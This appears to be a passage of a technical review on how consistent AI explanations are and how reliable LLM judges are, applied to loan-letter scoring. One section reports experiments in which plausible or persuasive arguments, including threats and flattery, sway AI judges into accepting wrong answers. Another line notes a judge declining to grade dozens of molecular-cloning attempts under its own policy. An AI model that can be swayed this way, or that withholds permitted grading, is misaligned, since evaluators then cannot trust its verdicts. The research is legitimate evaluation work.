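Some predictions fail by chance. Qwen3-32B's answers to the same question varied, so even a reader who always predicted its most likely answer would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%. Testers should run each case several times before calling a mismatch a contradiction.

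The positive result did not hold for open-ended tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses to ordinary requests, changed the requests and recorded the results. Explanations from two Qwen models did not help other language models predict those results. In a separate example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts, although it was just as famous.

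Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the two studies used different kinds of task. Credit decisions resemble the structured records more than the open-ended requests. But Karvonen and colleagues also selected for unexpected behaviour, and applicants most want explanations for unexpected refusals. When Karvonen and colleagues had a judge assess the explanations directly, its scores were unreliable, partly because the explanations often named something close to the real cause without matching it.

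When a letter narrates an attribution, the wording also affects how much a reader can predict. In Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about it. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exact matches:

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
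|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The fluent rewriting lost most of the benefit of the quoted sentence. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning should be treated with caution. In one published example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage does not mention that office, so GPT-5-mini only had to copy the answer.

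Developers can also train models to be more consistent. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic examples with consistent explanations. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a Llama model when its stated rules for refusing requests matched its behaviour. Another language model wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its own rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training, 92% after training aimed at the rules, and 62% after training aimed at the behaviour. A lender with inconsistent letters could likewise correct either the letters or the credit model.

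In early attempts, the models often ended up with the rule "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and predicts very little. Pres and colleagues countered this partly by using several judges with different ethical views, who would probably disagree about whether a response followed such a vague rule.

### Conflict and amount of change

Consistency and stability can each occur without the other. Suppose an attack changes the main reason in a letter from the loan term to the balance. The explanation has changed a great deal, but the two letters need not conflict, because the decision on the altered application may rest on different reasons. But adding a single "not" can make two otherwise nearly identical letters conflict.

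The terminology often hides this difference. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) defines the consistency of medical explanations as 1 minus a variance. In one version, a model explains the same case five times, a program measures how similar each explanation is to an expert's, and the variance is calculated from those five similarities. A model that repeated the same self-contradictory explanation five times would get the maximum score of 1.

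The formula is also insensitive to change. In one of the paper's examples, similarity fell from 0.87 in the first run to 0.32 in the fifth, when the explanation had become gibberish. If the other three runs had matched the first, the score would still be about 0.95.

The judge's consistency score in SRI is similarly ambiguous. The average of 0.67 in periods of stress could mean that the emphasis shifted a little in nearly every explanation, or that two thirds of the pairs scored 1 and the rest scored 0 because they contradicted each other outright. A lender might tolerate slight shifts everywhere but would need to investigate the contradictions.

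A feature-by-feature check of the two letters, like the one suggested for stability, would distinguish these situations, but the judge would also need both predictions. If an attack changes a prediction from high risk to low risk and Baviskar's template still opens with "High risk due to:", the second sentence contradicts the new prediction. A judge that compares only the two sentences could still give them a perfect score.

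## How repeatable a judge's scores are

Suppose one judge scores the consistency of the same two loan letters five times and gives 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Another judge gives 0.8 every time, although credit officers would give the pair 0.7. The scatter in the first judge's scores is random error, and the second judge's constant excess of 0.1 is systematic error. Chehbouni and colleagues, who draw on measurement theory from the social sciences, treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

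Averaging repeated runs reduces only the random error, so the excess of 0.1 remains however many runs are averaged. If single scores have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, so averaging four runs halves it.

The errors that repetition can remove also depend on what the tester changes between runs. A judge biased towards whichever letter comes first makes the same error every time the letters are in the same order. If the tester alternates the order, the error benefits each letter equally often and averages out. The wording of the prompt and the choice of judge can also add a constant error, which the tester can detect only by varying them.

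A very consistent model may still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce outputs with a given property and then check whether those outputs had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the result is a reason not to choose a judge for its repeatability alone.

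### Repeated runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely word and so repeat itself exactly. In practice it may not, because the servers that run it do not always perform the calculations identically.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three judges grade 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam on a scale of 0 to 10. Each judge graded every answer three times at temperature 0, with a different seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) each time:

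| Judge | Agreement across seeds (Krippendorff's alpha) | Average standard deviation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

On a scale of 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-5.4 Pro's grades would be about 0.04. For one answer, however, the standard deviation was 1.16 points out of 10, and 15 answers are too few to tell how common such cases are.

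In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of texts the same score in all three runs at temperature 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Small random errors in a judge's scores matter when the differences being measured are also small. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, describes ten runs of a GPT-4o mini judge on 200 cases per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the same as the typical difference between neighbouring models in the ranking.

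A judge can also look repeatable because it uses few values. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. When a judge uses so few values, its scores have little room to vary, but they would also miss a moderate change in an explanation.

Some reliability statistics are a poor measure of a judge's reliability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a coefficient that measures how strongly the yes-or-no items in a test correlate with one another. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for verdicts that contained no errors, so the 0.52 reflects the texts and the questions about them rather than the judge's reliability.

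### Reversed verdicts and circular preferences

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges without human labels. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had 13 models compare every pair of answers in both orders, so each model gave 30 verdicts on 15 pairs per question.

*Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs for which the two orders produce conflicting verdicts. For example, the judge may pick letter A when A comes first and letter B when B comes first. The models ran at their default temperatures, so this measure combines the effect of order with random error.

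*Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers letter A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing one preference makes a ranking possible, and this counts as two changes because the judge expressed that preference in both orders.

In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows three of the judges, along with 20 graduate students who worked on a sample of 50 questions:

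| Judge | Conflicting pairs, easy | Conflicting pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Students | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.2 | 6.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. That matches the figure for Gemini but not the one for GPT-5-Chat, which is 43.6%. The students' figures are not directly comparable with the models' because different students saw the two orders, so a disagreement between two people counted as a conflict.

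Circular preferences contributed little to the models' inconsistency. Every conflicting pair requires at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, 25% of the 15 pairs conflicted, which accounts for 3.75 of the 4.1 changes and leaves only about 0.3 for circular preferences. The order of the answers and random error account for the rest.

The letters before and after a mild attack differ only slightly, so they resemble the hard set. The judge in the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) rates how well two explanations agree rather than choosing between them, so its score should be the same in either order. A tester can swap the explanations, treat any difference between the two scores as error, and average the scores.

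### Wording and scale

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict on the same text when the instruction is reworded. In one pair of instructions, the judge had to say whether a statement was "factually correct" under one wording and whether it was "accurate" under the other. The test covered 880 items and 25 judges.

A judge may change its verdict even when the instruction stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore ran each instruction twice and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. The averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task:

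| Task | Possible answers | Change in agreement after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

Claude Haiku gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical, but only 79.2% of the time when it was reworded. Testing only with identical prompts would therefore have shown almost no inconsistency.

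Much of the loss on coherence was due to the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank by 59%, to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by one point. A coarser scale therefore makes a judge's scores more repeatable but less sensitive to small changes.

The subtraction can make an erratic judge look insensitive to wording, which is why the averages leave some judges out. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement on coherence fell only 5.4 points when the instruction was reworded, but it repeated just 67% of its ratings when the instruction was identical, so its agreement had less room to fall.

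A judge's repeatability also depends on how it is run. When Claude Haiku rated the same summaries through an agent program that sent them in batches of 50, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A lender should test a judge in the software that will run it.

The evidence is strongest for coherence and factual accuracy. On the other two tasks, after accounting for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the loss exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions require the same judgement, so some of the changes may be reasonable responses to slightly different questions.

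### Length and self-preference

A preference for length is hard to separate from a preference for quality, because a longer letter may give more reasons. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer response in about 70% of the usable comparisons in one of their data sources. A judge selected for its agreement with those people could also favor longer responses, whether or not they were better.

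*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats sensitivity to length and sensitivity to order as separate parts of a judge's reliability. For loan letters, a simple test would be to add sentences with no new information and see whether the score rises. Length should matter less in SRI, because Baviskar's template produces sentences of similar length before and after an attack.

Self-preference raises the same difficulty. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews research on whether judges favour their own outputs or those of related models. It warns that a simple comparison can mix bias with real differences in quality, since a strong judge may also be a strong writer. Tasks with verifiable answers help separate bias from quality.

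In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra had graded. The average score rose by 0.057, but Claude Opus 5's own score rose by 0.106, more than any other system's. This looks like self-preference, but systems with higher scores generally gained more, and Claude Opus 5 already had the highest score.

In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, replacing a GPT-5.6 judge with Claude Opus 5 raised Claude Opus 5's own score by 0.080 and Claude Fable 5.1's by 0.061. Three OpenAI models gained more, 0.101 to 0.108, whereas self-preference predicts larger gains for the Claude models. Self-preference should not affect SRI as Baviskar built it, because the sentences come from a template. A lender that uses a language model to write its letters could reduce the risk of self-preference by using a judge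 from another provider.

### Changing the judge

Replacing the judge usually changes the scores more than running it again. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 had a reliability coefficient of 0.977, while the agreement between two judges was 0.627. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) scored answers for how well they followed from retrieved documents. When Claude Opus 4.7 rescored 220 examples with the same instructions as the original GPT-5.1 judge, the two sets of scores had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 and a correlation of 0.44.

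*MA-Bench* allows a direct comparison of several sources of error. It measures how well each version of the judge agreed with human experts:

| Version of the judge | Kappa with experts | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, original prompt | 0.540 | |
| Same model and prompt, run again | | 0.004 in either direction |
| GPT-5.6, softened rules | 0.459 | −0.081 |
| GPT-5.5, original prompt | 0.405 | −0.135 |
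| Claude Opus 5, original prompt | 0.339 | −0.201 |

The softened rules may have changed what the judge had to look for, so the difference of 0.081 may not be due to wording alone. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.43, another sign that the task leaves room for interpretation.

Judges agree more when the material they are given determines the answer. For *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 regraded designs for molecular cloning. Its kappa with the original grades was 0.98 on tasks with experimental records and 0.65 on tasks without them. It also declined to grade 63 of the 450 attempts under its own safety policy, so changing the judge can also change which attempts get a score.

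Different judges often produce similar rankings but different absolute scores. In *MA-Bench*, the scores that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 gave the models had a rank correlation of 0.94, although Claude Opus 5 was more lenient to every model. The similar rankings are reassuring for a researcher comparing how steady two credit models' explanations are, but they are less helpful for SRI's alert levels, which depend on the absolute score.

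The most detailed study of such differences, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average. Yet each judge's scores correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in scores doesn't affect correlation. Two judges with similar correlations can therefore disagree widely about which students pass.

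Upgrading a judge had a similar effect. Severity shifted in all five comparisons between versions or generations of a model, by up to 133 points. A provider also retired one of the judges during the study. Averaging repeated runs made the scores more stable but not as accurate as a trained human rater's.

### From judge error to the index

SRI is the average of three components, so a third of any error in the judge's score reaches the index. Suppose the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.12. The corresponding error in SRI is 0.12/3 = 0.04 for a single run, and 0.04/√5, or about 0.018, for the average of five runs. Systematic errors do not shrink:

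| Error in the judge's score | Error in SRI, one run | Error in SRI, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random, standard deviation 0.12 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| Constant leniency of 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Shift of 0.133 after an upgrade | 0.044 | 0.044 |

A leniency of 0.10 is realistic, since Claude Opus 5's scores exceeded GPT-5.6's by about that much for some models in *MA-Bench*. The shift of 0.133 is the largest that Sunkavalli found, converted to a scale of 0 to 1. Both figures come from other tasks, so they indicate only how large the problem could be.

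An application with a true SRI of 0.647 is just below 0.65, the level under which Baviskar recommends manual review. If the judge has a constant leniency of 0.10, the index rises to 0.680 and the application is not flagged for review. If the judge also has the random error in the table, and this error is normally distributed, a single run is above 0.65 about 78% of the time, and the average of five runs is above it about 95% of the time. Averaging makes the wrong decision more likely because it evens out the low scores that would sometimes have triggered a review.

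Random error matters much less for Baviskar's published averages. Over 2,000 independent cases, a standard deviation of 0.12 in the judge's scores adds less than 0.001 to the uncertainty of the average SRI. A judge that is too lenient by a constant amount would still raise the values for calm and stress periods equally, so the gap of 0.22 between them would not change.

The gap would change if the judge were more lenient in one period than in the other. This could happen to a lender that calculated SRI every month if a provider updated the judge. If the new version were stricter by 0.133, the index would fall by 0.044 even though neither the credit model nor its explanations had changed.

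### Panels

A panel of different judges can average out errors that a single judge would repeat, but the benefit depends on how independent the judges are. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli of nine leading judges from seven model families. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.12. With nine independent judges, the error in the panel's average would have a standard deviation of 0.12/√9 = 0.04, which would add 0.013 to SRI. If the lender's nine judges were equivalent to only two independent ones, the standard deviation would be 0.12/√2, or about 0.085, which would add 0.028.

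Feng and colleagues found similarly modest gains. Panels of three judges were 2% to 15% less inconsistent than their best member, depending on the panel, the questions and the measure. Having copies of the same model debate the answers usually made the verdicts less consistent, although it helped one model on the hard questions.

Averaging a panel's scores cannot remove an error that all its members share. In the Thai study, three answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not say how to treat this omission. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. None of the 26 judges consistently agreed with the stricter examiner, and 22 gave scores in or near the 6 to 8 range.

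A lender with an unusually strict policy could therefore find that all the judges agree with each other but none applies the policy. Adding judges would not help, but a rule about the disputed cases might. Writing the criteria down once also makes a single judge's verdicts steadier. When Feng and colleagues had a model write one rubric for each question and use it to compare every pair of answers to it, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%.

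### Anchors

Anchors are texts with known scores that show where a judge's scale begins and ends. Some anchors for SRI need no human rater. Two identical sentences should score 1, and a pair in which every reason has reversed direction should score 0 or close to it. Credit officers could score some intermediate pairs. If the judge exceeded their scores by 0.1 on average, the simplest adjustment would be to subtract 0.1 from its scores.

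In Sunkavalli's study, calibration with essays that people had already scored nearly removed the constant differences. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a cutoff fell from 56% to 10%. An apparent decline of 133 points between groups of students, caused entirely by a change of judge, shrank to 0.1 points. Calibration with 30 to 100 essays gave most of the possible improvement.

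Calibration could not remove a judge's disagreements with people about individual essays. It also becomes outdated when the judge changes, so Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of texts regularly. A check with 20 essays detected four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest change would have required about 100.

### Correcting a pass rate

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, a tester can estimate the true share of good explanations even if the judge makes mistakes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from research on medical screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good explanations that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad ones that it rejects:

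corrected share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the paper's example, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. If half of 1,000 loan letters are good, the judge passes 450 of the 500 good letters and 150 of the 500 bad ones, so its pass rate is 60%. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is the true share of good letters.

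With these error rates, the raw pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of letters are good and too low when more are. It also understates improvements. If the share of good letters rises from 50% to 60%, the pass rate rises only from 60% to 66%.

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled letters, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labelled texts narrow the confidence interval to less than 0.1. This case is favourable because the judge passes only 30% of the texts, the corrected share is 0, and the interval cannot extend below 0. If the judge passes 60% of a very large set of letters, their method gives an interval of about 0.41 to 0.59 with 100 good and 100 bad labelled letters. Labelling more bad letters than good would narrow the interval somewhat, because this judge makes more mistakes on bad letters.

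The correction remains accurate if the proportion of good letters changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates may differ when the letters come from different models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one labelled sample for several models can reverse a comparison while the result still looks statistically certain.

In an invented example, half of model A's letters are good, and the judge has the error rates above. Only 45% of model B's letters are good, but its bad letters are more convincing, so the judge rejects just half of them. The judge passes 60% of A's letters and 68% of B's. If the tester uses A's error rates to correct both figures, the results are 50% for A and 63% for B, so the worse model appears better. The same could happen with explanations from calm and stress periods, so each period would need its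 own labelled sample.

To use this formula, Baviskar would have to ask the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether both explanations give the same main reason, instead of asking for a score between 0 and 1. The corrected share could then describe a whole period, but it would not show which verdicts were wrong, so Baviskar could not use it to decide whether a particular application needs manual review.

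## When a convincing explanation misleads the judge

Suppose a judge compares the accurate letter to the German loan applicant with a false but more natural one that lists the "critical" credit history as a ground for refusal. If the judge scores the false letter higher in all of a hundred runs, its preference is perfectly repeatable, but it is scoring how convincing the letters sound when the lender needs to know whether they are accurate.

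Researchers call this a lack of construct validity. A score has construct validity if it rises and falls with the property it is supposed to measure. A tester can check this with edits that change the property, which should change the score, and edits that change only the surface of the text, which should not. Arunkumar V cites a 2026 paper, *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, as evidence that judges that ignore surface edits also miss most of the edits that matter. Such a judge would do very well on a repeatability test, just as a constant explanation does on a stability test.

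### Fixed answers with different explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* describes an experiment called JUPE, which measured how much an explanation affects a judge's verdict on an answer. The judges were 14 models that accept both images and text. Each judge received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The images included medical scans, charts and pictures that often lead models to report things that are not there.

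GPT-5.4 mini had answered 180 such questions, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The researchers kept these answers fixed and changed only the accompanying text. Depending on the condition, the judge saw no explanation, a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, the step-by-step reasoning that had led to the answer, or an argument written with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery or threats.

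There were also two controls. One was a paragraph of generic phrases about careful examination and key visual elements, with nothing specific to the question. The other was reasoning about a different question of the same type. The table shows the average share of answers that the judges rejected:

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
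| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic phrases (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about another question (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The judge rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when they came with a plain justification, about the same drop as with deliberate persuasion. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric in an argument did not correlate with its effect. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rejection rate by 15.2 points, and an information-dense style, the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

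Plausible explanations changed even firm verdicts. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases when given a plausible explanation, but in only 10% when given the generic phrases. Most of the effect therefore depended on the text supporting the particular answer, not just on the presence of extra text.

Explanations can also lead judges to reject correct answers. In the last control, where the reasoning belonged to another question, the judges rejected more than half of the correct answers, although the instructions asked only whether the answer was right.

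### Discriminability and criterion

A judge that rejects fewer wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more lenient. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, represented as a point on a line. Correct answers tend to fall further right than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve. The judge accepts every answer to the right of some cutoff. *Discriminability* is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The *criterion* is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A negative criterion means the judge leans towards accepting answers.

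Both can be calculated from the two rejection rates. The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

criterion = [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)] / 2

Without explanations, the average rates were 42.4% and 23.3%, which give z values of −0.19 and −0.73. Discriminability is therefore −0.19 + 0.73 = 0.54, and the criterion is (−0.19 − 0.73) / 2 = −0.46. With plain justifications, the z values are −0.53 and −1.15. The same calculation for the two controls completes the table:

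| Text shown with the answer | Discriminability | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Generic phrases | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning about another question | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Discriminability hardly changes, while the criterion shifts a lot in both directions. If the plain justification had shifted only the criterion and left discriminability at 0.54, the judges would have rejected about 28% of wrong answers and 13% of correct ones. They actually rejected 29.7% and 12.6%.

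These values come from averaged rates. When the researchers calculated the change for each judge separately and then averaged the results, plain justifications shifted the criterion by −0.39 and raised discriminability by 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the change in discriminability ran from −0.16 to 0.26, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

Overall accuracy can hide a shift in the judge's criterion. With plain justifications, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 correct ones, so its accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

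With a different mix of answers, accuracy would even have risen. Suppose 90% of a lender's letters are correct and a judge has the rejection rates in the first two rows of the first table. Its accuracy would rise from 73% at the stricter criterion to 82% at the more lenient one, even though it would miss 70% of the faulty letters instead of 58%. A test of a judge should therefore report separate rejection rates for good and bad explanations.

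### Judges that resisted, and attempts to help the others

Adding an explanation lowered the rate at which the eight open models rejected wrong answers, by about 20 points on average. These models all have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The rate fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six proprietary models and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna seem to have different causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation, 67.7% with a plain justification and 69.8% with the generic phrases. It became slightly stricter with any extra text, whatever the content. With justifications, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers (38.5% instead of 28.1%) and fewer correct ones (16.7% instead of 22.6%), so the justifications apparently helped it tell correct answers from wrong ones.

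On a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, a plain justification lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8%, so its resistance on the first set may not carry over to other tasks. The average rejection rate for the 12 judges tested fell from 73.0% to 57.5%, and to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, even though the box marked the wrong object whenever the answer was wrong. A loan letter that quotes real figures from the application might gain credibility in a similar way.

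The judges also accepted some wrong answers to questions they could usually answer correctly. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on average. They rejected 83.7% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation, but about 77% when a persuasive argument came with them.

The researchers tried adding a single sentence to the instructions of ten judges, who then saw the persuasive arguments:

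| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

Without any explanation, these judges had rejected 40.2% of wrong answers, so even the best instruction recovered only about 6 of the 16 points lost. Asking the judges to be conservative mostly made them stricter with every answer. In signal detection measures calculated from the averages, the criterion moved from −0.95 to −0.79, but discriminability rose only from 0.52 to 0.55.

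The effect varied widely between judges, which the averages don't show. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, but also raised its rejection of correct answers from 9.8% to 24.8%. The same instruction made InternVL3.5-8B slightly more lenient. A lender would have to test such an instruction on the judge it plans to use.

### From answers to explanations

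JUPE measured verdicts on answers, but a judge of loan letters rates the explanation itself, so applying the result to loan letters is an inference. The two tasks are most alike when the judge checks a letter against a table of SHAP values. The table then corresponds to the image, a claim such as "your credit history raised your risk" to the answer, and a further sentence, perhaps linking past arrears to future ones, to the explanation. That sentence makes the claim more believable but doesn't affect whether it matches the table.

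The effect may be smaller for letters. The judges in JUPE could answer only 52.1% of the main questions themselves, so they often had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the explanation. Reading the sign of a number in a table is closer to the easy questions, where the loss was about 7 points. The judges also ran at the lowest reasoning settings available. However, when six of the open models had to reason before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

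To test this directly, a lender could show a judge a letter with one reversed reason, with and without a sentence that makes the reason sound natural, and compare the rejection rates. The problem is probably minor for the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) as Baviskar built it, because the template produces only feature names and numbers. It would be more serious if a language model wrote the explanations.

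### People change their ratings too

Human ratings are an imperfect standard for detecting this problem because explanations can sway people as well as language models, as Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) found in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life, half of them about social situations, and took the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private and quiet, and the argument against was that many people share theirs.

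These arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. They only described circumstances in which the answer would be more or less likely. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average ratings for the social questions:

| Argument shown | People, correct answer | People, wrong answer | OpenAI models, correct answer | OpenAI models, wrong answer |
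|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 3.99 | 2.26 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 4.25 | 3.14 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.28 | 1.52 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.38 | 2.42 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect, lowering people's ratings of correct answers by well over a point. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but, surprisingly, lowered people's ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers who see an obvious answer defended as "plausible" may infer that it is at most plausible and lower their ratings. The same arguments raised the models' ratings of correct answers. A model used as a judge could therefore reward a superfluous justification that would lower a human reader's rating.

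Showing arguments on both sides did not restore the original ratings. Without arguments, people rated correct answers 1.76 points higher than wrong ones. The gap was 1.03 points with arguments in favour, 0.87 with arguments against and 0.97 with both. The OpenAI models showed almost the same pattern. Showing both sides thus moved the ratings closer to the middle of the scale without making them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

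As in JUPE, the ratings were of answers, so this too is indirect evidence about ratings of explanations. But it affects how testers should validate a judge. If the human raters and the judge both read a persuasive text before scoring, the text may push both scores in the same direction, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that either score is right. For properties with a definite answer, such as whether a letter reverses a reason, an answer key is a safer standard than a panel of readers.

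### True reasons that do not help

A judge can also fail because it is asked a question that has little to do with what the reader needs. In Arunkumar V's public-housing case, the explanation cited the right regulation and gave a true reason, the family's assets, but left out the home that also barred admission. A judge asked whether the reasons were correct would have no reason to mark the explanation down, even though it would not help the family.

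Arunkumar V calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if changing the facts it cites, without changing what the person is asking for, could reverse the decision. The rules alone determine when this is possible. Each independent reason for a refusal is a set of facts that is enough to justify it, and an explanation has recourse validity only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every set.

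In the housing case, one set contains only the assets and the other contains only the home, so the explanation has to mention both. When reasons overlap, the explanation can mention only what they share. Suppose a lender refuses long loans to people with low balances, and also refuses them to people without a steady job. An applicant who falls under both rules needs to hear only about the loan length, because shortening the loan removes both reasons.

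Overlaps of this kind were rare. Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs, including the rules for public housing, food assistance and student aid in the United States. In six of the seven, at least 95% of the possible refusals with several reasons could not be reversed by correcting only one. These figures count possible combinations of circumstances, so they don't measure how often real applicants run into the problem.

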